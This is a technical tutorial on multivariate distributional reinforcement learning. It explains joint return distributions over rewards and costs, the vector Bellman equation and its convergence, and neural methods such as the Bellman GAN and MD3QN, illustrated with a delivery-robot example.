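# Joint return distributions in reinforcement learning with several rewards and costs

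## Vector returns and why the joint distribution matters

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Most methods estimate the total reward the agent can expect from each situation. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the probability of each possible total. Its multivariate form estimates the joint distribution of several totals, which gives the probability of each combination, such as the number of deliveries a robot completes and the amount of damage it causes. Separate distributions for each total omit how the totals are related, but the joint distribution includes it. For example, if a robot fails to deliver in one run out of ten and causes damage in one run out of ten, the joint distribution shows whether both happen in the same runs or never in the same run.

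### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the robot's position and battery charge, say), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. Because the policy and the world can both be random, two runs from the same state can end very differently.

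The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Discounting gives later rewards less weight and keeps the sum finite when a run never ends.

Some tasks have objectives that do not combine easily into a single number. *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (Freirich, Meir and Tamar, 2018) gives clinical trials as an example. The reward then becomes a vector with one entry per objective, and so does the return. Suppose that a run lasts three steps and that the pair (task reward, safety cost) takes the values (1, 0), (0, 3) and (5, 0). With γ = 0.9, the vector return is (1 + 0.81 × 5, 0.9 × 3), or (5.05, 2.7). The entries can be any per-step signals that one adds up over time, which are called cumulants. *Foundations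 of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cumulant can even be a marker of which state the agent is in.

The joint return distribution is the probability distribution of the random vector return from a given state (and action) under a fixed policy. The distribution of one entry alone is a marginal distribution. Summing the joint probabilities over all values of the other entries gives the marginal, but the marginals do not in general determine the joint distribution.

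### What a critic stores

A critic estimates returns and is typically a neural network that takes a state as input. Policy evaluation means estimating the returns of a fixed policy, rather than finding a better one. One could run the policy to the end many times and average the results, but the usual method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, updates the critic's estimate for a state after every step, using its estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate for the current state is 5, and the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.14.

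An ordinary critic stores the mean return for each state and action, or one mean per entry when the reward is a vector. Two actions can have the same mean and very different risks, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to motivate learning distributions instead of means. The modern form of this approach dates from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Earlier work had used the return distribution for specific purposes such as risk-aware behaviour, but Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued in the 2017 paper that it matters for learning in general. A scalar distributional critic stores the whole distribution of a single return. Their algorithm, C51, does this with 51 probabilities on fixed, equally spaced return values. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) later built on this representation to learn risk-averse policies.

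A joint critic stores a distribution over vectors. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced MD3QN, an algorithm whose network outputs 200 sample vectors for every action. For one reward and one cost, that makes 200 pairs, or 400 numbers, the same as two separate scalar critics with 200 samples each. The joint critic also records which reward goes with which cost, so shuffling the costs among its pairs would change the joint distribution, whereas shuffling either of the separate critics' lists leaves both marginals unchanged.

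### Three policies with the same marginals

In the delivery robot example, the reward return is 10 if the robot delivers and 0 if it fails, which happens with probability 0.1. The cost return is 20 if the robot damages something, which also happens with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The following three policies all fit this description.

Under the policy Together, collisions cause the failed deliveries, so every run with damage is also a failed run. Under Apart, the robot sometimes gives up early, with no delivery and no damage, and sometimes forces its way through, with a delivery and some damage, so no run has both a failed delivery and damage. Under Independent, deliveries fail because of a flat battery, which is unrelated to collisions, so failure and damage coincide only by chance, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

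Comparing the policies with one number each requires a scalarisation, a function that turns the vector return into a single score. Here the score is the reward minus half the cost. The table gives the probability of each (reward, cost) pair, followed by two summaries of the score.

| Policy | (10, 0), score 10 | (0, 0), score 0 | (10, 20), score 0 | (0, 20), score −10 | Mean score | CVaR of score at 10% |
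|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 8 | −10 |
| Apart | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 8 | −1 |

The mean is 8 in every row. The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, here the worst tenth. For a score the worst cases are the lowest, and for a cost they are the highest. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it for returns as

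CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the value that a fraction u of outcomes does not exceed. Under Together, the worst tenth of runs all score −10. Under Apart they all score 0. Under Independent, the worst tenth consists of a 0.01 share at −10 and a 0.09 share at 0, so the average is (0.01 × −10 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.1 = −1.

Many texts use a shorter formula, the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* states it for continuous distributions, and that restriction matters in this example. The 10% quantile of the score under Independent is 0, but outcomes at or below 0 have a total probability of 0.19. The formula therefore averages over the worst 19% of runs instead of the worst 10%, and gives about −0.53.

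For any policy with these two marginals, the joint distribution has one free parameter, the probability q that both bad outcomes happen in the same run. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, and the CVaR of the score at 10% is −100q. The marginals therefore limit the CVaR to the range from −10 to 0, but no amount of further data about reward alone and cost alone can narrow that range.

Coinciding bad outcomes are sometimes preferable. The chance of a clean run, meaning a delivery with no damage, is 0.9 under Together and 0.8 under Apart, because Together's failures occur in fewer runs. Someone who wants as many clean runs as possible should therefore choose Together, despite its worse tail. Comparing the policies by either their tails or their chances of a clean run requires the joint distribution.

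### Questions that the marginals answer

Much of reinforcement learning with costs does not need the joint distribution. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, E[R − λC] = E[R] − λE[C], however reward R and cost C depend on each other, so two ordinary critics are enough to estimate it. A constraint on one component depends only on that component's marginal distribution. For example, all three policies have an expected cost of 2, a damage probability of 0.1, and a CVaR of cost at 10% equal to 20.

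Risk-averse safe reinforcement learning often doesn't need the joint distribution of reward and cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains separate quantile critics for reward and cost, and computes the CVaR from the cost critics alone. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a utility function to the distribution of total cost, and combines the result with the reward only in the policy update, using a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. A joint critic would add nothing to either objective. Even when an agent learns a joint distribution, its performance may depend mostly on the means if the goal is a high expected total. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) raise this possibility in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* because agents trained with one of their objectives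 played Atari games very well, even though that objective matched return distributions poorly.

Whether a nonlinear scalarisation u makes the joint distribution necessary depends on where u is applied. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that when u is nonlinear, the order of applying u and taking the expectation matters, which gives two criteria. The scalarised expected return, u(E[G]), applies u to the average vector, so it needs only the means and would rate our three policies equally for any u. The expected scalarised return, E[u(G)], applies u to the outcome of each run and then averages. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the first criterion suits a user who benefits from many executions of a policy, and the second suits a user for whom a single execution counts. The second would therefore suit a patient who undergoes a treatment once.

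Sometimes the marginals are enough to compute even the expected scalarised return. This is true when u is a sum of functions that each depend on one component, such as x₁² + x₂², which the same paper uses to show how the two criteria can disagree. The joint distribution is needed when u cannot be written as such a sum, for example when a user requires a minimum on every objective at once.

A third option is to apply u to the reward vector at each step and sum the results, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) presents alongside the other two. This gives an ordinary problem with one scalar reward. It suits cases where the combination of rewards at a single moment matters, such as high speed close to a pedestrian, but not preferences about the totals of a whole run.

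### Questions that need the joint distribution

The clearest use of the joint distribution is to compute the probability of an event that involves several components. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must respect limits on both its distance to other cars and its speed. They argue that marginals give the probability of meeting several constraints together only if the constraints are independent, which they seldom are in practice. They tested this in a maze with three colours of reward, where the agent had to collect a return above 0.6 in every colour. One agent chose actions by the probability of success under the joint distribution. Two others had only marginals, and maximised either the sum or the product of the three separate probabilities. The agent with the joint distribution did significantly better than both. The delivery robot example shows how the sum and product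 can fail. For "delivers" and "causes no damage", the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the product is 0.81 under all three policies, so neither rule can rank them. However, the maze was built to have correlated constraints, so the result does not show how common such tasks are.

Conditional questions also depend on the joint distribution. The average cost among failed deliveries is 20 under Together, 2 under Independent and 0 under Apart, and an operator who has just seen a delivery fail would want to know which applies.

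The joint distribution also gives the tail risk of a score that mixes components, like the last column of the table, but there is a simpler method if the designer knows in advance that the score will be reward minus half the cost. The designer can subtract half the cost from the reward at every step and train a scalar distributional critic on the result. Because the return is a sum, the return of the combined signal equals the score. The joint distribution becomes useful when the weight is undecided or differs between users, since Wiltzer and colleagues note that it yields the full return distribution of every weighted sum of the components. The simpler method fails when the score is nonlinear in the totals. For example, a penalty for runs that end with high damage and no delivery can't be converted into equivalent per-step penalties unless the state also includes the running totals.

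*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) uses a single learned joint distribution for the CVaR of a scalarisation, event probabilities, constraints on probabilities and conditional tails. Accurate estimates are hard to get because a critic that stores M equally weighted samples cannot represent an event rarer than 1/M. It needs at least 100 samples to represent the joint failure under Independent.

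Freirich and colleagues introduced the vector form of the distributional approach in 2018 with the Bellman GAN, a pair of competing neural networks that learns to generate samples of the vector return. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues replaced the competition between networks with a direct measure of distance between sets of samples. In 2024, Wiltzer and colleagues presented tractable algorithms that provably converge. In 2026, Debes and Tuytelaars proposed sliced divergences, which compare two joint distributions by comparing the distributions of weighted sums of their components.

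## The Bellman equation for vector returns

The joint return distribution can be computed without simulating whole runs, because the Bellman equation relates the return from a state to the return from the next state. The equation works for vectors much as it does for single numbers. For example, the three-step run from the previous section has rewards (1, 0), (0, 3) and (5, 0), with γ = 0.9. The return from the second step onwards is (0, 3) + 0.9 × (5, 0) = (4.5, 3), so the return of the full run is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (4.5, 3) = (5.05, 2.7), as before.

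### The equation and its operator

Let x be a state, r(x) the reward vector there, and G(x) the random vector return from x under a fixed policy. The policy and the world together determine a random next state X′. The distributional Bellman equation for vectors is

G(x) =ᴰ r(x) + γG(X′),

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. To sample the right-hand side, one draws a next state, draws a return from that state's distribution, multiplies it by γ and adds r(x). The drawn return need not be the one that followed in any actual run. By the Markov property, any fresh draw from the next state's distribution will do.

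Freirich and colleagues wrote the equation with a discount matrix equal to γ times the identity, so all components share one discount (Debes and Tuytelaars also treat more general matrices). Taking expectations gives the ordinary Bellman equation V(x) = r(x) + γE[V(X′)], where V(x) is the vector of mean returns. Keeping a single component of the original equation gives the scalar distributional equation for that reward or cost.

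In practice nobody knows the distribution of G at the start, so one begins with a guess and improves it. Write η for a table that assigns a distribution over vectors to every state. The Bellman operator T turns one such table into another:

(Tη)(x) = E over X′ of (b)₍#₎ η(X′), with b(z) = r(x) + γz.

The symbol # denotes the pushforward, the distribution that results from applying the function b to every outcome. The expectation averages probabilities, not return vectors. If the next state has a return of (10, 0) or (0, 20), T produces a distribution with two possible outcomes rather than one averaged vector. The table of true return distributions is a fixed point of T because applying T leaves it unchanged.

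### How a shared next state correlates the components

Suppose a delivery robot in state x has to cross a yard, and the crossing itself brings no reward and no cost. With probability 0.9 the robot gets across, and its return from there is always (10, 0). With probability 0.1 it falls into a ditch, and its return from there is always (0, 20). With γ = 0.9, the return from x is (9, 0) with probability 0.9 and (0, 18) with probability 0.1.

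The return from each of the two next states is deterministic, so the correlation between reward and cost arises only at x, where one random event determines both components.

Two separate scalar critics could both be exactly right at x. One would store a reward of 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the other a cost of 18 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Combining the two as if they were independent would give the last column of this table.

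| Return from x | True probability | Marginals combined as if independent |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| (0, 18) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (9, 18) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |

The combination gives the outcome with no reward and a cost of 18 only a tenth of its true probability. It also gives a total probability of 0.18 to two outcomes that cannot happen.

Zhang and colleagues built other mazes on the same principle, in which the agent moves in random directions. In one, collecting the reward on one side rules out the reward on the other, so the two returns are negatively correlated. In another, the agent gets either both rewards or neither, so the returns are positively correlated.

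The equation above assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. Often it depends on the next state too, as when the fall into the ditch itself causes damage. Lee and Kosorok (2024), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with High Dimensional Reward*, state that the immediate reward and the later return are then dependent through the next state, but independent given that state. A sample of the right-hand side must therefore take its reward and its next state from the same transition. Suppose that a fall immediately causes damage of 5, with no further reward or damage afterwards. The return from x is then (9, 0) or (0, 5). Drawing the damage from one transition and the next state from another would sometimes produce (9, 5), which combines a successful crossing with the damage of a fall.

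### The covariance recursion

The covariance of a reward R and a cost C is E[RC] − E[R]E[C]. It is negative when high rewards tend to come with low costs. For a vector return G(x), the matrix Cov G(x) contains the covariance of every pair of components, with the variances on its diagonal.

A recursion for this matrix follows from the law of total covariance. For a random vector Y, the law reads

Cov Y = E[Cov(Y | X′)] + Cov(E[Y | X′]).

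The first term is the covariance that remains, on average, once the next state is known. The second comes from differences between the mean vectors of the possible next states. Now set Y = r(x) + γG(X′). The reward r(x) is a constant, so it drops out of every covariance. The discount multiplies both components, so it comes out as γ². Once the next state is known, the mean of G(X′) is V(X′) and its covariance is the matrix for that state. The result is

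Cov G(x) = γ² ( E[Cov G(X′)] + Cov V(X′) ).

For the robot in the yard, the first term is zero, because the return is certain in both next states. In the second term, V(X′) is (10, 0) or (0, 20), with mean (9, 2). The product of its components is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 9 × 2 = −18, and multiplying this by 0.81 gives −14.58. Calculating the covariance directly from the two outcomes at x gives the same result, 0 − 8.1 × 1.8 = −14.58.

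The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, an earlier state w might lead to the yard with probability 0.5 and otherwise to shutdown with a return of (0, 0). The first term is then half of −14.58, or −7.29. The second term comes from the difference between the mean vectors (8.1, 1.8) and (0, 0). It is 3.645, positive because entering the yard raises both the expected reward and the expected cost. The covariance at w is 0.81 × (−7.29 + 3.645), about −2.95. In the yard, the robot never receives both a reward and a cost, but a robot that never enters the yard receives neither, which weakens the negative relationship at w.

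Applying the recursion to its own first term again and again gives a sum over all future steps:

Cov G(x) = Σ γ²ᵗ E[Cov(V(Xₜ) | Xₜ₋₁)], with t = 1, 2, 3, …

When rewards depend only on the current state, every bit of covariance between components therefore originates at some step where the next state is uncertain and the possible next states differ in the expected value of both components. Steps with a certain next state contribute nothing. When the reward R depends on the next state, the same derivation gives

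Cov G(x) = E[Cov(R | X′) + γ² Cov G(X′)] + Cov(E[R | X′] + γV(X′)).

In the version of the yard where the fall itself has a cost of 5, this formula gives −4.05. The simpler recursion would give zero because no cost follows the fall.

*Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the covariance recursion for undiscounted runs of fixed length. The components are features of the state, and a task is a list of weights w that turns the features into a reward. The variance of the weighted return is wᵀ Cov G(x) w, so one stored matrix per state and action is enough for every task. For the score used earlier, reward minus half the cost, w is (1, −0.5) and the variance at x is 29.16. Treating reward and cost as independent would halve it to 14.58. Gimelfarb and colleagues rate each action by its mean score plus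 β/2 times the score's variance, with a negative β for an agent that avoids risk.

The covariance takes much less memory to store than the joint distribution, but it can be zero even when reward and cost are dependent. Suppose that a return has a reward of 0, 5 or 10, with 0 and 10 equally likely, and that the cost is 20 when the reward is 0 or 10 and 0 when it is 5. The reward then determines the cost, but their covariance is zero. Learning the joint distribution requires a way to measure how far an estimate is from the true distribution.

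### Distances between joint distributions

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of mass and asks for the cheapest way of rearranging it into another. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each point y to each point z. The p-Wasserstein distance between distributions μ and ν is

W_p(μ, ν) = ( inf E‖Y − Z‖ᵖ )^(1/p),

where the infimum, the greatest lower bound, runs over all pairs (Y, Z) in which Y has distribution μ and Z has distribution ν. For p = 1 it is the least average distance that the mass must travel.

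Turning the true distribution at x into the one that assumes independence requires moving a mass of 0.09 from (9, 0) to (0, 0) and another 0.09 from (0, 18) to (9, 18). Each piece moves a distance of 9, so the total mass times distance is 2 × 0.09 × 9 = 1.62. Comparing the rewards and the costs separately would give zero for both.

For p = 1 there is an equivalent definition:

W₁(μ, ν) = sup ( E f(Y) − E f(Z) ),

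where the supremum, the least upper bound, runs over all functions f whose value never changes by more than the distance between two points. The Bellman GAN of Freirich and colleagues relies on this form, with a neural network in the role of f. In the example, a suitable f equals 9 at (9, 0) and (0, 18), and 0 at the other two points. Its average is 9 under the true distribution and 7.38 under the independent one. The difference is again 1.62, which proves that no cheaper transport plan exists.

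Finding the best transport plan becomes expensive in several dimensions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the search. It uses a kernel k, a function that assigns a number to each pair of points, often as a measure of similarity. With Y and Y′ drawn independently from μ, and Z and Z′ from ν,

MMD²(μ, ν) = E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(Y, Z) + E k(Z, Z′).

This expression is the square of the MMD, as the proofs of Wiltzer and colleagues make clear, although they give it as the definition of the MMD itself. The difference affects the rate of convergence below.

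A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The dot product of two vectors fails this test, since its MMD is just the distance between the two means. The Gaussian kernels that Zhang and colleagues train with pass it. So do the energy-distance kernels, which are built from the Euclidean distance to a power α:

k(y, z) = ½ ( ‖y − y₀‖^α + ‖z − y₀‖^α − ‖y − z‖^α ), with 0 < α < 2.

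The reference point y₀ cancels when one inserts this kernel into the formula for the squared MMD, which leaves

MMD²(μ, ν) = E‖Y − Z‖^α − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^α − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖^α.

The squared distance is therefore the typical separation between the two distributions, minus the typical separation within each. For the two distributions at x, α = 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.111 and an MMD of about 0.334. At α = 2 the formula reduces to the squared distance between the means, which would be exactly zero here because both distributions have mean (8.1, 1.8). This is why α is restricted to values below 2.

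### Why repeated updates converge

An operator is a contraction if applying it to any two tables multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. The distance between two tables is the largest distance between their entries for the same state. If T is a contraction, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has only one fixed point and that applying T repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table at a finite distance from it. The fixed point of T is the table of true return distributions.

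Bellemare and colleagues proved that the operator for a single reward contracts the Wasserstein distance by a factor of γ. Zhang and colleagues proved the same for joint distributions. Wiltzer and colleagues proved that the joint operator contracts the MMD by a factor of γ^(α/2) with energy-distance kernels, which generalises an earlier result for one reward. Neither factor depends on the number of rewards.

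Both results have the same proof. Take two tables η₁ and η₂, and let D be the largest distance between their entries. First consider a single next state x′. In both tables, the operator replaces each return z at x′ by r(x) + γz. Adding r(x) moves both distributions by the same vector, so the distance between them doesn't change, a property called shift-invariance. Multiplying by γ changes every distance ‖y − z‖ to γ‖y − z‖. Every transport plan between the two distributions then moves mass γ times as far, so the Wasserstein distance is also multiplied by γ.

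Discounting by γ multiplies each term ‖y − z‖^α in the energy distance by γ^α, a property known as homogeneity. The squared MMD is a linear combination of averages of these terms, so it also shrinks by a factor of γ^α, and the MMD shrinks by a factor of γ^(α/2).

The last step is to mix over the next states. Both tables use the same transition probabilities, so the two mixtures have the same weights. For the Wasserstein distance, applying each next state's plan to that state's share of the mass moves the mass an average distance of at most γD, and the best plan for the mixture moves it no further. For the MMD, the kernel represents each distribution as a point in an abstract space, its mean embedding, and the MMD is the ordinary distance between two such points. A mixture's embedding is the weighted average of the embeddings of its parts. Because the two averages use the same weights, they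 are no further apart than the furthest pair of parts for the same next state, so the distance is at most γ^(α/2)D. These bounds hold at every x, so they hold for the whole table.

In the yard example, a table that stores the independent distribution at x has an error of 1.62 there in Wasserstein distance. At a state that always leads to x, one application of the operator produces an error of 0.9 × 1.62, or about 1.46, whatever the reward at that state. With α = 1, the MMD error shrinks from 0.334 to 0.317.

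With γ = 0.9, the Wasserstein result guarantees that 44 applications of the operator reduce the distance to below 1% of its initial value, while the MMD result with α = 1 guarantees this only after 88. Both results describe the same sequence of tables, and the counts differ only because the distances are measured differently. With α = 1 the MMD grows like the square root of the separation between outcomes, so reducing the MMD to 1% of its initial value requires reducing the separation to 0.01%.

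The proof works only for some distances. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the operator is not a contraction in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose one table puts all the mass at (0, 0) and another puts it all at (1, 0). After one application with zero reward and a discount of 0.9, the outcomes are (0, 0) and (0.9, 0). These are closer together but still different, so the total variation stays at its maximum of 1. Bellemare and colleagues note similar results for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Kolmogorov distance.

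Gaussian kernels are characteristic but not homogeneous, so the theorem of Wiltzer and colleagues does not cover them. If two point masses are very far apart relative to the width of the kernel, their squared MMD is close to its maximum both before and after discounting brings them closer together, so no contraction factor below 1 holds for every pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove convergence in one distance but train with another. Their proof of convergence to the full joint distribution also applies only to a fixed policy. When the agent picks the action with the highest expected total at each step, they prove only that the expected total converges.

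Lee and Kosorok's 2024 analysis, which Wiltzer and colleagues cite as concurrent work, extends the Wasserstein result to rewards in a separable Banach space, a space with a notion of length in which limits behave well and which may have infinitely many dimensions. Their motivating example is a brain scan, treated as a continuous function over three-dimensional space. Conditioning on the next state makes the immediate reward independent of the later return, and the contraction by γ in W₁ then follows much as it does above. They also show that a finite vector can approximate such a return as closely as one likes, under a condition that keeps nearly all the probability within a compact set, but they give no general method for constructing that vector. In the more structured case of a Hilbert space, where a random function can be written as a series of uncorrelated terms, they construct it by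 keeping the first few terms.

All of these results assume that T is applied exactly. This requires knowing the transition probabilities and having enough memory to store distributions whose number of support points can grow exponentially with the number of applications. A learning agent has only sampled transitions and a critic of fixed size.

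## Neural models that sample the joint return

Three methods published between 2018 and 2023 use sampled transitions to approximate the Bellman operator for vector returns. The Bellman GAN turns random noise into sample returns, MD3QN outputs a fixed list of return vectors for each action, and fitted likelihood estimation fits a probability model to recorded transitions. An older, simpler design that is still in use keeps a separate estimate for each source of reward.

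### One estimate per reward source

In many tasks, the reward is a sum of parts, such as points for different kinds of enemy in a video game. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which Van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives the critic one output per part. Output n estimates the mean return from part n, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum over all outputs. The separate outputs give the network extra training signals about how the parts make up the total. Zhang and colleagues cite HRA as evidence that these signals help an agent learn from less experience.

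HRA's training target for source n is

yₙ = rₙ + γ max over a′ of Qₙ(x′, a′),

where Qₙ(x′, a′) is the estimate for source n after action a′ in the next state x′. Every source therefore assumes the next action that suits it best. Suppose the next state is a junction with a red reward of 10 on the left and a green reward of 8 on the right, and the agent can only go one way. With γ = 0.9 the targets are 9 for red and 7.2 for green. Their total is 16.2, although no run can collect more than 9. RD², a variant that Lin and colleagues published in 2020, uses one next action for all sources, the one with the highest summed value, and so gets targets of 9 and 0. A joint critic also has to use a single next action, since a vector return describes one run.

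HRA and RD² store only means, and separate distributions for each source would still not capture how the sources' returns vary together. This may not matter for an agent trained only to maximize the expected total. *Momba* (2026) describes a multi-objective agent with one distributional critic per reward, each a separate output layer on a mostly shared network. This agent performed almost identically to one with a single distributional critic for the weighted total.

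### The Bellman GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Freirich and colleagues showed that the distributional Bellman equation has the same structure. Their generator takes a state x, an action a and random noise u, and outputs one return vector G(x, a, u). For the same state and action, drawing new noise gives another sample from the same joint distribution.

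Each update starts from an observed transition (x, a, r, x′) and a next action a′ from the policy. The generator produces a vector for the current state and another for the next state, and the target is r + γG(x′, a′, u′). This target takes the place of the real data. Only the reward in it comes from the environment, and the rest is the generator's own output at the next state. The discriminator f takes a state, an action and a return vector, and outputs one number. The two networks compete over

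E f(x, a, r + γG(x′, a′, u′)) − E f(x, a, G(x, a, u)).

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this difference and the generator to reduce it. If f could be any function whose values at any two return vectors differ by at most the distance between those vectors, the maximum of this difference would be the Wasserstein distance W₁, by the second definition in the previous section.

A trained discriminator only approximates that maximum. In the yard example, the true distance between the joint distribution and the one that assumes independence is 1.62, but a discriminator with the right shape and two-thirds of the height would give 1.08. A discriminator that is a function of the reward plus a function of the cost would give zero, because the two distributions have the same marginals. So the discriminator has to learn how reward and cost interact before the generator can get any signal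 about their correlation.

The estimate can also be too high, because Freirich and colleagues limit the slope of f with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that encourages the right slope but does not enforce it. If f were 20% too steep, the estimate in the example would be 1.94. They also update the discriminator only five times for each generator update, so it may not reach its optimum before the generator changes. For these reasons, the contraction theorem for W₁ does not guarantee that the two networks converge to the true joint distribution.

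Freirich and colleagues tested the method in a maze with eight kinds of reward. Zhang and colleagues later listed their main additions to this work as a convergence proof for the joint Bellman operator, a loss with an unbiased gradient, and a direct comparison between learned and true joint distributions.

The Bellman GAN can also guide exploration. If the reward vector includes the next state, with a discount of zero for those entries, the matching entries of the return equal the next state, so a single generator can learn both the returns and the transitions of the environment. Freirich and colleagues give the agent a bonus for visiting places where the model still fits badly. They measure this by the size of a training gradient, since a surprising transition would change the network's weights much more than a familiar one. They tried the bonus on the 2-Face Climber task. A single random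 outcome can produce a large gradient even when the model is already right, so the bonus may draw the agent to randomness as well as to novelty.

### MD3QN

MD3QN, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, has a critic that uses a particle representation, which stores a distribution as equally weighted points. The network outputs the positions of the points, so they can differ from state to state. MD3QN has no discriminator or noise input.

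The input is an image of 84 × 84 pixels. The layers of DQN, an earlier deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari games, reduce it to 512 numbers. A new final layer then outputs M × N × A numbers, where M is the number of particles (200), N the number of rewards and A the number of actions. With two rewards and six actions this makes 2,400 numbers. One update on a transition (x, a, r, x′) has four steps:

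1. A slowly changing copy of the network, called the target network, outputs 200 vectors for every action in x′. For each action, the algorithm sums the components of each vector and averages the sums. It picks the action a′ with the highest average.
2. Each of the 200 vectors Z′ᵢ for a′ gives a target Yᵢ = r + γZ′ᵢ.
3. The main network outputs its own 200 vectors Zᵢ for x and a.
4. The algorithm computes the squared MMD between the two sets, which is proportional to the sum of k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) − 2k(Zᵢ, Yⱼ) + k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j, and changes the weights to reduce it.

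The term k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) pushes the network's vectors apart, and −2k(Zᵢ, Yⱼ) pulls them towards the targets. The last term does not depend on the weights being trained, so it does not affect the gradient.

Each particle stands for one possible run, so it has to hold all components together. Take ten particles for state x in the yard, nine at (9, 0) and one at (0, 18). Swapping the cost of the last particle with the cost of one of the others gives eight particles at (9, 0), one at (9, 18) and one at (0, 0). The lists of rewards and costs don't change, so a loss that compared each component separately would be zero. The kernel in MD3QN depends on the distance between whole vectors. With k(z, y) = exp(−‖z − y‖²/256), the squared MMD between the two sets is about 0.008, so the loss penalizes the swap.

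All 200 targets in an update come from the same next state. In the yard, every target is at (9, 0) after a successful crossing and at (0, 18) after a fall. A network that minimised the average Wasserstein distance to these sets would put all 200 vectors at (9, 0) and leave out the fall, because moving a vector towards (0, 18) reduces the distance in 10% of updates and increases it in 90%. The average squared MMD is lowest with 180 vectors at (9, 0) and 20 at (0, 18), which is correct. This is the practical benefit of the unbiased gradient. The loss never reaches zero, even for a perfect critic, because each set of targets differs from the true mixture, so its value during training is a poor measure of accuracy.

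The kernel is a sum of Gaussians of different widths, k(z, y) = Σ exp(−‖z − y‖²/w). Both narrow and wide Gaussians are necessary. For two vectors that are 9 apart, w = 1 gives a value so close to zero that the gradient vanishes, while w = 256 gives 0.73. For two vectors that are 0.1 apart, w = 256 gives more than 0.9999, almost the same as for identical vectors, while w = 1/256 gives 0.08. After comparing three sets of widths, Zhang and colleagues chose 17 values of w from 1/256 to 256.

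They connect their Wasserstein contraction theorem to the MMD loss by arguing that if the MMD to the target were exactly zero for every state and action, each update would apply the Bellman operator exactly, and the theorem would hold. In practice, 200 particles cannot reproduce most targets exactly, and a small MMD does not imply a small Wasserstein distance. If one particle should be at the origin but is 100 away, the Wasserstein error is 0.5. If it is 1,000 away, the error is 5, but with these kernel widths the squared MMD is about 0.00085 in both cases, and the particle gets almost no pull back towards the origin. This is a weakness for rare, large costs. The energy-distance kernels of the previous section grow with distance, but even with them the loss is not convex in the particle positions, so training can get stuck.

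By default, MD3QN chooses actions using only mean returns, so modeling the joint distribution can improve play only indirectly, through better features inside the network. In the maze with constraints, the agent instead compared actions by the share of particles that met every constraint, and Zhang and colleagues used the same rule to choose the next action in the target.

### Results in mazes and Atari games

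Zhang and colleagues use mazes to test whether the learned joint distribution is accurate. The agent sees only an image and cannot go back to a square it has visited. In the two mazes from the previous section, a green square gives a random amount between 0.2 and 0.6, and a red square gives one between 0.4 and 0.9. A third maze has four colours with more complicated correlations.

After 1.25 million frames of training, they compared the critic's 200 vectors for the starting position with 200 returns from real runs. In plots of pairs of rewards, the two sets matched closely in all three mazes. They also compared three ways to produce the vectors, using the same loss:

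| Network output | MMD to true distribution |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of 200 vectors | 0.026 |
| Noise joined to the state features | 0.204 |
| Noise embedded and multiplied with the state features | 1.541 |

The noise-based designs resemble the Bellman GAN's generator, but this result shows only that they did worse with an MMD loss. The kernel widths w mattered about as much. Sixteen widths from 0.01 to 100 gave an MMD of 0.036, while the whole numbers from 1 to 10 gave 1.348. The rewards in these mazes are at most 1, and with w = 1 two returns that differ by 0.2 have a kernel value of 0.96, so the kernels in the second set were too wide to distinguish returns whose differences mattered. A user with rewards on an unfamiliar scale would have to choose the widths again.

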